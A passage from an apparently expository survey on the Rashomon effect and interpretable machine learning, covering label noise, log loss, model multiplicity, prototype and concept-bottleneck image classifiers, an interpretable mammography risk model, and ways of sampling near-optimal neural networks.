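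Her experience with noisy data came from New York City's power grid, where from 2007 her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions. The records included trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and information about underground cables going back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines did no better than logistic regression. The logistic regression models also let power engineers spot problems in the data, and the engineers' comments improved the project's accuracy.

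In Rudin's account of the theory, noise alone does not guarantee an accurate simple model, because the packing theorem's closeness assumption must also hold.

Rudin and colleagues make interpretable models the default for many high-stakes decisions, with three exceptions. They accept a black box if it is 100% accurate, and give the example of lesion detection in medical images. They also accept one if nobody needs a reason for the output, as when software marks out regions in a medical image, or if there is no practical way to create an interpretable model. It is unclear how far the third exception applies to images and text, because researchers dispute whether a practical way exists.

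They also accept that simplifying an already chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The outputs of a fixed black box contain no randomness, so imitating it is a noise-free problem even if the original data were noisy. Suppose that a black box and a small tree each classify 72% of loan applicants correctly but disagree on 15% of them. An analyst who judged the tree by how well it copied the black box would reject it, even though it predicts equally well.

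That defence is much weaker when the black box is nearly always right, as on clean image data. A readable model that often disagrees with the black box must then often be wrong. For example, if an image network classifies 99% of photographs correctly and a readable model agrees with it on only 85%, the readable model can be at most 86% accurate.

### How noisy the labels are

For an object in plain view, such as the chair in Rudin's example, the picture settles the correct label. Recorded labels are less reliable. Semenova and colleagues cite reports that real-world datasets have between 8.0% and 38.5% label noise, and their sources include work on image classification with massive, noisily labelled data. In a two-class problem, 8% noise would shrink a 10-point gap to 8.4 points, and 38.5% noise would shrink it to 2.3. The range is too wide to show what is typical for images, and it does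 not by itself show how much of the noise comes from careless labelling rather than real ambiguity.

If someone labels a photograph of a chair "table", the photograph still shows a chair. A simple model may come within a few points of a network when both are scored against such labels, yet trail it by the full 10 points when both are scored against what the pictures show. For loan defaults, the recorded outcome is the correct label, since the borrower either repaid or did not, so the smaller gap is the real difference in accuracy.

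Faulty labels could still help simple models compete, because a flexible network may memorise some of the errors during training and lose part of its advantage, as the second step of the path predicts. Testing this would require training models on the faulty labels and scoring them on corrected ones.

Other images and sentences are inherently ambiguous. A blurred photograph may not contain enough information to tell a chair from a stool, and careful readers may disagree about a sarcastic review. Asking many people to label the same item would measure this noise, because they would still disagree after mistakes were corrected. But a dataset's average disagreement would not be enough to predict how well a simple model will do, because in Semenova and colleagues' formula for non-uniform noise, each mistake counts in proportion to 1 − 2r for the case on which the model makes it.

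Suppose annotators agree completely on 90% of the images and split evenly between two labels on the other 10%, so the average noise is 5%. Now take a simple model that differs from the best one on 10% of the images. If those are the ambiguous images, the expected accuracy gap is zero. If they are all clear images, the gap is the full 10 points. If the same 5% noise were spread evenly over the dataset, the gap would be nine points. So to judge whether label noise lets simple models match the best one on an image or text dataset, we need to know whether they fail on the same items that annotators disagree about.

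The noise level depends on the question as well as the kind of input. The manhole data contained text, but the outcome was an explosion that might or might not happen. A medical scan could be used to decide whether a tumour is visible, which may have a nearly certain answer, or to predict whether the patient will be alive in five years, which does not. Rudin's term "non-noisy" fits object recognition much better than it fits uses of images in general. For forecasts from scans or written notes, the argument from noise could apply almost as it does to tabular data, if some simple model class can represent the useful content of the input.

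### Why large models win at predicting the next word

Next-word prediction is a noisy language task. After "she poured herself a cup of", the next word may be "tea" or "coffee", and the earlier words may not determine which. Large neural networks outperform simple models at this task, even though the argument from noise might suggest that simple models would be competitive.

Much of the explanation lies in the loss. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word. Its *log loss* is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next, measured in units called nats. If the true probabilities are p and the model's forecast is q, the expected loss is

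H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The first term, the *entropy*, is the loss of a perfect forecaster and measures how unpredictable the text is. The second, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra loss from forecasting q when the truth is p. It is zero only when q equals p.

Suppose the next word is equally likely to be "tea" or "coffee". A 50/50 forecast has an expected loss of 0.693 nats, which is the entropy of the next word. A 60/40 forecast has an expected loss of −½ ln 0.6 − ½ ln 0.4 = 0.714 nats, about 0.020 higher. Every model's expected loss includes the entropy, so it cancels when two models are compared. A Rashomon set with a tolerance of 0.01 nats would therefore exclude the 60/40 forecast, even though the next word is as random as a coin toss.

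The error rate would not show this difference, because a model is right half the time whichever word it names, and the factor 1 − 2r is zero. Even a forecast of 99/1 has an error rate of 50%, although its log loss is 2.31 nats. Small differences in log loss add up over a long text. Over 1,000 such words, the 50/50 forecast typically gives the text a probability about 700 million times higher than the 60/40 forecast does.

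(Squared loss has a similar property. Semenova and colleagues showed in their earlier study that the Rashomon volume for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights, does not depend on the target values at all. Noise in the targets therefore cannot change it. Their later results on label noise use the error rate, and they say that it is not yet clear how to extend them to other classification losses.)

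Label noise still matters under log loss. Random flips pull the true probabilities towards 50/50, which reduces the excess loss from getting them wrong. If a model swaps the two probabilities in a tenth of cases, its average excess loss is 0.176 nats when the truth is 90/10 but only 0.034 when it is 70/30. Uncertainty about the next word, however, is mostly part of the pattern the model has to learn, and the probabilities shift with the grammar, the topic and the facts mentioned earlier. A simple model that ignores one of these influences has a higher excess loss, and the difference will be detectable in a large enough body of text.

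This example is consistent with Rudin's theory because it may not meet the theory's second condition. Simple functions may be unable to represent how the probability of a word depends on everything before it. But the example shows that the level of noise alone doesn't predict which kind of model will be more accurate. Rudin and colleagues write that the type of data and the level of noise together indicate whether optimised simple models are likely to be accurate enough. For next-word prediction, the type of data must matter more than the level of noise.

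This does not automatically apply to text classification. If models sort complaints into two categories and only the error rate matters, ambiguous complaints shrink the gap between models just as ambiguous images do.

### Multiplicity that more data removes

Noise is one of several reasons why many models can be equally good. Parikh (2026), in *Why are there many equally good models?*, sorts the causes into three groups:

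- *Statistical multiplicity* comes from limited samples and noisy outcomes, and Parikh holds that it fades as the data grow.
- *Structural multiplicity* comes from the problem itself, for example when the loss has many separate low points or when an important variable is missing. More data of the same type does not remove it.
- *Procedural multiplicity* comes from the analyst's methods, such as random starting weights, early stopping or a restricted model class. Better algorithms or broader classes could in principle reduce it.

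A statistical tie between the two models in the table disappears with enough test data. On 100 test cases with clean labels, the perfect model leads by about 10 points, with a standard error of 3. With 30% of the labels flipped, it leads by about 4 points with a standard error of 3.1, so an analyst could easily mistake the two models for equals. On 10,000 cases with the same noise, the lead is still about 4 points, but the standard error is only 0.3, which is small enough to tell the models apart.

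Parikh's claim that statistical multiplicity vanishes with unlimited data holds fully only if the tolerance shrinks as the data grow. More data removes the doubt about which model is better, but it does not restore the six points that the noise took off the gap. If the tolerance stays at five points, the simple model remains in the Rashomon set however many cases the analyst collects. Whether the tolerance should shrink depends on the use. A lender might accept a loss of four points in return for a readable model, but would then be judging that readability justifies the loss, no longer claiming that the models are equally accurate.

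The distinction matters for images and text, where datasets are often very large. Their statistical multiplicity should be lower than that of a credit dataset with a few thousand rows, but plenty of multiplicity can remain. Rudin and colleagues cite work by Alexander D'Amour and colleagues on eye and skin images and on how language models link pronouns to people. In that work, changing only the random seed could dramatically alter a model's behaviour. According to Parikh, such models perform equally well on held-out data but behave differently when the data change, and collecting more data from the same source does not settle which model is right.

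The Rashomon effect clearly exists for images and text, but noise may have little to do with it. Noise gives a reason to expect simple models to perform as well as complex ones, whereas differences in random seeds do not, since a hundred networks that differ in their seeds can all be good and all be black boxes.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) tested some of these procedural causes separately. They trained pools of 100 neural networks, varying only the starting weights, only the order of the training data, only *dropout* (which switches off random units during training), or all three. They used two image datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and three tabular datasets.

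Varying the starting weights often gave a wider spread of accuracy, so fewer networks fell within the tolerance, but their predictions differed more. Varying the data order or dropout generally put more networks in the set, and their predictions were more alike. This is a problem for inferring a set's contents from its size. Rudin's informal argument depends on a set being both large and varied, and on these data a larger set was often less varied. The experiment tested only one network design for each kind of data, so it could not have found an interpretable model.

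A restricted model class is another procedural cause. Parikh points out that if the class excludes the true relationship, many models in the class may approximate it equally poorly, as shallow trees over pixels might.

### Wide margins and MNIST

A problem with little noise can still suit simple models if it has wide *margins*, meaning that its classes are far apart. Rudin and colleagues give the example of MNIST, where the labels are not noisy but almost any method does well. They treat wide margins as a cause of a large Rashomon effect, separate from noise. Parikh uses the same dataset to argue the opposite, that wide margins reduce multiplicity.

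A small example shows how both could describe the same facts. Suppose 100 cases lie on a line from 0 to 1, with 50 "no" cases on the left, 50 "yes" cases on the right and an empty stretch between them. The model class is every cut-off between 0 and 1, and a model answers "yes" to everything above its cut-off. Every cut-off in the empty stretch classifies all the cases correctly, so 10% of the models are perfect if the stretch covers 10% of the line, and 80% are if it covers 80%. But all the perfect cut-offs give the same answers on the data, so they produce only one of the 101 possible prediction patterns, however wide the stretch is.

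The number of models in the Rashomon set grows with the margin, but the number of prediction patterns does not grow here. Semenova and colleagues drew this distinction in their earlier study, noting that the ratio counted over models tends to be larger when margins are larger, while the pattern ratio behaves differently.

Rudin and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument if multiplicity means the number of good models, which is also how Parikh formally defines the Rashomon set. If most reasonable models succeed on MNIST, as he remarks, then the set is large. His claim makes more sense if multiplicity means conflicting predictions, because models that are all nearly perfect can disagree on only a few cases. But an interpretable model can exist without such disagreement, as long as one of the many functions that separate the classes is readable.

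Wide margins can thus make simple models possible for images even without noise, but a margin depends on how one measures distance. MNIST digits are centred and uniform, so classes can be far apart even in raw pixels. Two photographs of the same chair from different angles may differ more, pixel by pixel, than photographs of a chair and a table against the same wall. If a neural network first converts the photographs into features that place chairs far from tables, a very simple rule over those features may be accurate, but people could follow it only if they could tell what the features mean.

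## Interpretable image classifiers compared with black boxes

Building an interpretable model that predicts as well as a black box proves that such a model exists for that task. This *proof by construction* does not rely on the packing theorem, and it holds regardless of how large the Rashomon set is, how noisy the labels are or whether simple functions lie close to complicated ones. However, it covers only one dataset, one measure of accuracy and one tolerance, and only people who agree that the model is interpretable will accept it.

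For images, researchers have mostly built neural networks with a readable final stage. In their survey *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) concede that people may be unable to follow the whole calculation from pixels to features. They ask instead that people can check by eye which feature the network has extracted and follow how the features combine into a prediction. A seven-leaf decision tree for credit meets a higher standard, since a loan officer can inspect every step.

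### What a fair comparison requires

Nearly all of these classifiers start with a *backbone*, a convolutional network that turns an image into numerical features. Developers usually *pretrain* the backbone on a large general collection such as ImageNet and then adjust it to the task. The choice of backbone can change accuracy by several points. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports black-box accuracies from 74.6% to 82.3% on one set of bird photographs, depending on the backbone. An interpretable model with a good backbone could therefore beat a black box with a poor one and still be several points less accurate than a black box with the same backbone.

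A fair comparison gives both models the same backbone, pretraining data, and training images, with the same resolution, cropping, and any extra human-added labels. The researcher should set the tolerance for the accuracy gap in advance, since it is easy to call a gap small once it is known.

This matched comparison measures how much accuracy is lost by making the model interpretable. Showing that the model is close to the best image classifiers still requires comparing it with the best available black box.

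### Prototypes of bird parts

Chen and colleagues' network, ProtoPNet, is a *prototype model*, which classifies an image by comparing its parts with learned parts of training images. They tested it on CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The network classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. The backbone turns the photograph, resized to 224 × 224 pixels, into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes one patch of the photograph.
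2. The network has ten stored prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a training photograph.
3. For every prototype, the network calculates the squared distance d² to each of the 49 cells and turns it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a very small constant. A squared distance of 1 gives a score of about 0.7, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.
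4. It keeps the highest of the 49 scores, which measures how strongly the part appears anywhere in the photograph.
5. It multiplies the scores by fixed weights and adds them up for each species. The species with the highest total is the prediction.

In one example, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scored 6.499 for similarity to a prototypical head of that species and 4.392 for a prototypical wing. For each score, a user can see the training patch behind it, the matching region of the new photograph and the number of points contributed. Step 4 takes the maximum, so it finds a bird part wherever it is in the photograph, just as the rule "is any pixel bright?" finds a bright pixel anywhere.

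Training has three stages. In the first, gradient descent adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. The loss includes the usual penalty for wrong answers and two other terms. One pulls some patch of each training image towards a prototype of the image's species, and the other pushes the image's patches away from the prototypes of other species.

In the second stage, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species. Until then, a prototype is a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. After the replacement, the user sees the same patch that the network uses in its calculation. An earlier prototype network by Oscar Li and colleagues needed a separate decoder to draw its prototypes, and the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures for natural images.

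The replacement could reduce accuracy. Chen and colleagues prove that it leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a lead of at least about 14 points, so the guarantee covers only confident predictions.

The third stage adjusts the final weights and pushes those between each prototype and species other than its own towards zero. The model then relies little on reasoning such as "this is a sparrow because it does not look like a woodpecker".

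Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with black boxes that had the same backbones and the same cropped photographs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

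The standard deviations over three runs are between 0.1 and 0.4 points, so most of these differences are too large to be due to chance. ProtoPNet did better with the two VGG backbones, where the black box was weakest, and worse with the other four. The best single ProtoPNet scores 2.1 points below the best black box in the table.

Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%. B-CNN, a black box from earlier work, reached 85.1% on cropped photographs. This comparison favors ProtoPNet, because combining several networks usually makes black boxes more accurate too. The combined model keeps the same form as a single ProtoPNet, but it has 30 prototypes per species for a user to check.

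The cropping used bounding boxes that came with the dataset. On whole photographs, three single ProtoPNets reached only 72.7% to 75.7% accuracy, and their combination reached 80.8%, compared with 84.1% for B-CNN. On a second dataset, of 196 car models, single ProtoPNets were within three percentage points of their matched black boxes. A combination of three reached 91.4%, about the same as B-CNN's 91.3%.

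### Named concepts

A prototype has a picture but no name. A *concept bottleneck model* predicts named concepts first and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. It has the form

ŷ = f(g(x))

where x is the image, g is the *concept encoder*, which gives each concept a score, and f turns the scores into a prediction ŷ. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such models from ordinary networks. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and they added a penalty for wrong concept scores. The training images need concept labels, but new images do not.

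They compared three ways of training the two parts. The *independent* method trains g to predict the concepts and trains f separately on the true concepts, so f is not trained on g's mistakes before the two are combined. The *sequential* method trains g first and then trains f on g's predictions. The *joint* method trains both at once and minimises the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. It approaches the sequential method when λ is very large and produces an ordinary black box when λ is near zero.

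One task was to grade the severity of arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify the species in the CUB photographs from 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. All models for a given task used the same pretrained backbone. The x-ray column gives the root mean squared error, which is roughly the typical distance between the predicted and true grades.

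| Model | Knee x-rays, error in grades | Birds, share wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Black box | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Black box with concepts as a side task | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck models were at least as accurate as the black box, and the sequential model did about as well as it even with a quarter of the data. The task suits the design unusually well because radiologists assign the grade using these same concepts. The grade depends on little else, so a model that predicts it from the concepts alone loses very little information.

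On the birds, the joint model was 2.4 points worse than the black box, and the independent and sequential models were more than six points worse. Their concept encoder got 3.4% of the attributes wrong, about four of the 112 for each bird. The joint model came closer to the black box because its training can alter the concept scores to improve species prediction. The scores may then carry information beyond the concepts they are named for, a problem known as *concept leakage*.

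The last row of the table is the fairest comparison because that network, like the bottleneck models, was trained with concept labels, which the ordinary black box did not have. Koh and colleagues trained it to predict the concepts as a side task, without making the final answer depend on them. Its error on birds was 3.7 points lower than the joint bottleneck's, and on the x-rays it was about as accurate as the bottleneck models, given the variation between runs. The bottleneck therefore did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays, but much of its advantage over the ordinary black box may have come from the extra labels.

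A doctor can see the x-ray model's ten scores, but the f that combines them was a small three-layer neural network. Rudin and colleagues note in their survey that this step often remains a black box. Koh and colleagues also tried a single linear layer, which is easier to read, and found similar accuracy, so the proof by construction for knee grading does not depend on the three-layer network.

A doctor who notices a wrong concept score can correct it, and the model then updates its grade. In a simulation that used the recorded concept values as corrections, fixing two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections helped less when f was a linear layer, a disadvantage that Koh and colleagues could not explain.

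They also worked out when a bottleneck should help in a simplified case in which every relationship is linear and the label depends on the input only through the concepts. The *excess error* is the error above the lowest possible. As the training set grows, the excess error of an independent bottleneck divided by that of a direct model is at most

((k/d)σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

Here k is the number of concepts, d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the label and in the concepts. With ten concepts, 1,000 inputs and label noise whose variance is ten times that of the concept noise, the ratio is at most 0.1. If the two variances are equal, it is at most about 0.5. Label noise thus gives interpretable models a second possible advantage, separate from the one that Semenova and colleagues described, because a model can learn from clean concept labels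 when the final labels are unreliable. The benefit shrinks as the training set grows, because both excess errors approach zero.

The ranking of the models can also depend on the source of the test images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black box got 62.7% of the test images wrong and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. The bottleneck did better because the same attribute had appeared against many backgrounds during training. Koh and colleagues designed the test to penalize reliance on the background, and they do not expect every set of concepts to help equally.

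*Concept whitening*, which Zhi Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, is another way to put concepts into a network. It removes the correlations between the units of one layer and aligns chosen units with named concepts, so that information about "lamp", for example, passes through one unit. The concept examples can come from a separate dataset. According to Rudin and colleagues, concept whitening makes the concepts purer than in a standard network without reducing accuracy. Some units in the layer remain unnamed, and information that affects the prediction can pass through them, so the network can match a black box's accuracy while part of its reasoning stays hidden.

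### Breast cancer risk from mammograms

Bird species and knee grades are mostly visible in the image, but whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years is not. Because that forecast is noisy, the argument from label noise implies that simple models have a better chance of matching a black box's accuracy.

Mirai is a black box that predicts breast cancer risk from the four standard images of a screening mammogram, two of each breast. A ResNet-18 backbone extracts features from each image, and a *transformer*, a network that combines information from all its inputs, turns these features into five risk scores, one for each of the next five years. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) tried to find what Mirai relies on and to build a simpler model from it.

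When researchers replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, Mirai consistently predicted low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. This showed that Mirai depends on differences between the two breasts.

AsymMirai predicts risk only from differences between the left and right breasts. It passes the four images through the same ResNet-18 layers as Mirai and compares the left and right features at each location. For each of the two views, it finds the small window with the largest difference, then averages the two results into a single risk score. Because AsymMirai has no transformer, each feature still corresponds to a place in the image. A radiologist can therefore see the windows that produced the score, although the features themselves are as uninterpretable as Mirai's.

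Donnelly and colleagues compared the models on screening mammograms from Emory University's EMBED dataset. The full study included 81,824 patients, but the accuracy figures come from a smaller group with enough follow-up. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

| Cancer within | Patients | AsymMirai AUC | Mirai AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 16,314 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 3 years | 8,408 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
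| 5 years | 5,419 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The performance gaps between AsymMirai and Mirai are statistically significant (P values of 0.002 or less), although Donnelly and colleagues describe the two models as performing similarly. AsymMirai's five-year AUC is 0.16 above chance, about three quarters of Mirai's 0.21. AsymMirai therefore belongs to the Rashomon set if the tolerance is 0.05 in AUC, but not if it is 0.01. The correlation between the two models' scores is about 0.7, so differences between the breasts account for roughly half of the variation in Mirai's scores.

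AsymMirai was trained on other Emory patients, whereas Mirai was trained on patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, according to the review *Applying artificial intelligence technology to assist with breast cancer diagnosis and prognosis*. This difference probably helped AsymMirai, and the gap might have been larger if both had been trained at the same hospital.

The study also reports a three-year AUC of 0.92 for patients in whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same tissue at successive screenings. Of the 10,001 patients with repeated screenings, 549 met this consistency condition, and only 183 of those contributed to the AUC. The cut-off for consistency also appears to come from the same data. The result may help radiologists decide when to trust the score, but it is not evidence that AsymMirai performs as well as Mirai on patients in general.

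The visible window did make some errors easy to recognise. Three of six example patients received a raised score but did not develop cancer. In each case, the window or the images showed a likely cause, such as an implant missing from one view, poor positioning or benign calcifications. Mirai gave the patient with the implant a low risk but also overestimated the risk for the other two, and a radiologist could not have recognised those errors from its output.

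The dissertation *Many Near-Optimal Interpretable Models for High-Stakes Machine Learning Deployment and Discovery* (Donnelly, 2026) calls AsymMirai's performance "near state-of-the-art", which fits the figures better than "similar" does. AsymMirai shows that a much simpler final stage can recover most of a black box's accuracy on a medical forecast, but a gap remains even though the forecast is noisy. AsymMirai is only one simplified design, and a richer interpretable model might do better.

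### Whether these networks belong to the Rashomon set

Rudin and colleagues conclude in their survey that interpretable vision networks lie within the Rashomon set, because networks with prototypes or separated concepts have been as accurate as the same networks without those constraints. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further and write that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate interpretable model, even for deep neural networks. Their two examples are ProtoPNet and a network for brain recordings whose filters correspond to frequency bands and regions that neuroscientists already use.

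Whether the survey's conclusion is right depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of one percentage point and each network's own black-box version as the reference model, three of the six ProtoPNets on cropped birds are in the Rashomon set, but the joint concept bottleneck for birds is not. At four points, all of these models are in the set. If the reference is instead the best black box in the ProtoPNet comparison, even the best single ProtoPNet is in the set only when the tolerance is at least 2.1 points. Rudin and colleagues recommend a tolerance small enough to have little or no practical significance, but how small that is depends on the use. Two extra mistakes in a hundred may not matter in a birdwatching app but could matter a great deal in cancer screening.

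The clearest success is on knee x-rays, where the interpretable model did at least as well as every black box that Koh and colleagues trained. For birds, cars and mammograms, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that interpretable models score at most a few points lower than black boxes. The papers that Rudin and colleagues cite report losses on some backbones and tasks, so their claim that interpretable models have not proven less accurate on fixed datasets goes too far. They are right that these losses are far smaller than the usual talk of a trade-off suggests.

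### Broader tasks

Birds, cars and knees are narrow subjects. Every image in such a dataset shows the same kind of object with the same parts, and experts already have words for the differences. By contrast, ImageNet's standard benchmark has 1,000 classes that range from dog breeds to kitchen tools. A ProtoPNet with ten prototypes per class would need 10,000 prototypes to cover them.

In 2019, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge designed BagNets, interpretable variants of the standard ResNet-50 network, to classify ImageNet photographs. A BagNet scores each small patch of a photograph separately and then combines the scores without regard to where the patches are, so a user can see exactly how much each patch contributed. With patches 33 pixels wide, the correct class was among the network's top five predictions for 87.6% of the images, compared with roughly 93% for an ordinary ResNet-50.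 This raised the error rate from about 7% to about 12%. A BagNet cannot use the overall shape of an object or the arrangement of its parts. It also provides no name or prototype to explain why a patch counts in favour of a class.

Concepts are also harder to supply for broad tasks. Rudin and colleagues note that natural scenes contain too many concepts to label, and that people tend to label only the objects a task requires. Properties such as "cosy" or "modern" belong to a whole room, so a prototype of one small part cannot represent them. Networks designed to discover concepts without labels worked on simple images but performed poorly on realistic ones. For example, one network found fragments of strokes instead of digits in street photographs of house numbers.

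Supporters of interpretable models attribute such gaps to differences in the effort put into each kind of model. Chen and colleagues suggest that more extensive training could narrow the gap between ProtoPNet and the best networks. Rudin and Carlson add that interpretable models are harder to build, and that most people who use machine learning never try.

The history of both designs supports this reply, because in each case the earlier failure was due to one version of the design. Researchers built concept-based classifiers for faces and animals in 2009, and neural networks trained directly on the labels soon overtook them. Koh and colleagues say that this created the impression of a trade-off between accuracy and readable concepts. When they rebuilt the design with a modern backbone, it worked as well as a black box on the knee x-rays. The prototype design improved similarly when Chen and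 colleagues dropped the decoder and compared parts of images instead of whole images.

But effort improves black boxes too, so the reference model becomes more accurate over time. An interpretable model that matched the best black box in one year may be outside the Rashomon set a few years later. Researchers can also use the reply about effort to excuse any gap, however large or persistent. The reply would be easier to test if they kept the backbone and data fixed and recorded whether the gap narrowed as they improved the interpretable design. ProtoPNet's results on the two VGG backbones show that its form does not always reduce accuracy, but later designs still have to remove the losses on both ResNet backbones.

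### What a failed attempt can show

One success proves that an accurate interpretable model exists, but a failed attempt does not prove that none exists, because it tests only one design, list of concepts and training method. Training may have missed a better model of the same form, or a different form may work, as in the bright-pixel example.

Repeated failures to find a suitable model are evidence that none exists, but its strength depends on how good the attempts were. Suppose the initial probability that such a model exists is 50%. If each attempt had a 20% chance of finding such a model if it exists, ten independent failures would reduce that probability to about 10%. If the chance were 2%, they would reduce it only to about 45%. Attempts that share a backbone, a list of concepts and a training method are not independent, so ten variants of one design may provide little more evidence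 than one.

A stronger negative result is possible for a precisely defined class of models. Suppose, for example, that a bottleneck model may use only yes-or-no values for a fixed list of attributes, and that 10% of the photographs show species that each have the same attributes as one other, equally common species. The model cannot tell the two species in such a pair apart, so it must get at least 5% of all photographs wrong, however well it is trained. Adding an attribute that distinguishes the species in each pair would remove this limit, so the result applies only to models that use the original list.

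To prove that no interpretable model is accurate enough for a task, one would have to define the whole class of interpretable models and rule out every model in it. Dziugaite and colleagues could reason about interpretable models without defining them, but this proof would need a definition, and people are still developing new kinds of interpretable image models. For example, a proof written before ProtoPNet that covered pixel trees and whole-image prototypes would have missed networks that compare parts of images.

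## Collections of near-optimal image models

Each training run of ProtoPNet or a concept bottleneck model produced one accurate network. If many other networks do about as well, a user who finds a flaw in one could switch to another without losing accuracy. Researchers now have several ways to collect such networks, but no method can list them all.

### Why a network's Rashomon set cannot be listed

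TreeFARMS can list every good decision tree of limited depth because the number of possible trees is finite, but a neural network's weights vary continuously. If one setting of the weights has a loss below the threshold, a small enough change to any weight keeps the loss below the threshold, so the Rashomon set has infinitely many members.

Most of these members are not usefully different, because many weight settings give the same or nearly the same function. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that even a long list of good networks could be uninformative. Researchers instead collect a finite sample and measure how much its members differ. Some of these measures are only lower bounds for the full set. For example, the share of images on which at least two good models disagree can only rise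 as researchers add models to the sample.

Deciding which networks belong in the set also needs care, because a large network can memorise its training data. Hsu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The network classified 99.96% of the training images correctly but only 59.5% of the test images. Networks with very different test accuracies could all have a training loss near zero, so Feng and colleagues use validation data to decide membership instead.

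### Retraining from new random seeds

The simplest way to sample good networks is to train the same design repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues did this for image classifiers, medical imaging systems, language models and clinical risk predictors, as D'Amour recounts in *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021).

The team checked that the networks had almost the same test accuracy. They then gave each network a *stress test* of behaviour that ordinary test accuracy does not measure, such as its accuracy on pixelated photographs or its sensitivity to the type of camera that took a medical image. Results varied much more between seeds on the stress tests than on the ordinary test, sometimes ten times as much.

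D'Amour and his colleagues named this problem *underspecification*. The data and the demand for accuracy don't fully determine a model's behaviour, so the rest depends on an arbitrary seed. D'Amour reports that the problem has grown as models have improved, even though a model that predicts natural phenomena very closely might have to reproduce the processes behind them. Accuracy in vision and language rose because researchers searched ever larger families of networks, and the networks they found often rely on image features that people either cannot see or treat as secondary.

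Breiman's remedy was to average the good models. According to D'Amour, averaging can improve results on stress tests, but when the models vary widely, the average can do worse than the best one. Another response is to compare models on more measures. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) puts two models in the same Rashomon set only if they are close on every measure in a list. If the list includes accuracy on pixelated images, many of the networks that D'Amour's team trained would no longer count as equally good. A set that is large when defined by test accuracy alone could be much smaller once the user has stated all the requirements.

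Retraining large networks takes a lot of compute. Ganesh and colleagues also warn that choosing the best of many trained models can overfit the data used to compare them.

### Random changes to a trained network

Hsu and colleagues avoid retraining by applying dropout to a trained network. In one version, they multiply the weights by random numbers with mean 1 and variance α. Each draw gives a new network, which belongs to the sample if its loss is within the tolerance.

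They also prove that small changes are safe. With probability at least 1 − ρ, the loss rises by no more than

(Mᴷ‖X‖² / ρ) × ((mα + 1)ᴷ − 1)

Here K is the number of layers, m is the width of the widest layer, M limits the squared size of each layer's weights, and ‖X‖² is the average squared size of the inputs. The bound approaches zero as α does, but it grows very quickly with depth. With 16 layers, a width of 512 and α = 0.1 (the highest value in the CIFAR-10 experiments), the last factor alone exceeds 10²⁷. By comparison, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, one of the losses the bound covers, is at most 2. For deep image networks, the evidence that a changed network is still good therefore comes from measuring its loss rather than from the bound.

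Dropout is much faster than retraining. On CIFAR-10 with a VGG-16 network, dropout took 4.1 seconds per model and retraining took 485. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-50, dropout took 1.3 seconds and retraining took 3,985. However, retraining found more varied models. Dropout produces only close neighbours of the network it starts from, whereas a new training run can end in a different region of low loss. Hsu and colleagues got more varied predictions from 100 dropout networks when they started from five retrained networks instead of one.

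Another test applied dropout to YOLOv3, a network that draws boxes around people in photographs. The altered networks differed from the original by as little as half a percentage point in average precision, a standard score for object detection, but gave conflicting results on roughly 30% to 50% of the samples.

The networks in the CIFAR results are near-optimal only relative to a weak reference model. Hsu and colleagues trained their VGG-16 for just seven passes through the data, and it reached 81.6% test accuracy. Networks of this design usually exceed 90% with longer training. Models that perform about as well as an 82% network may be quite different from those that perform about as well as a 93% network.

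### Editing a prototype network

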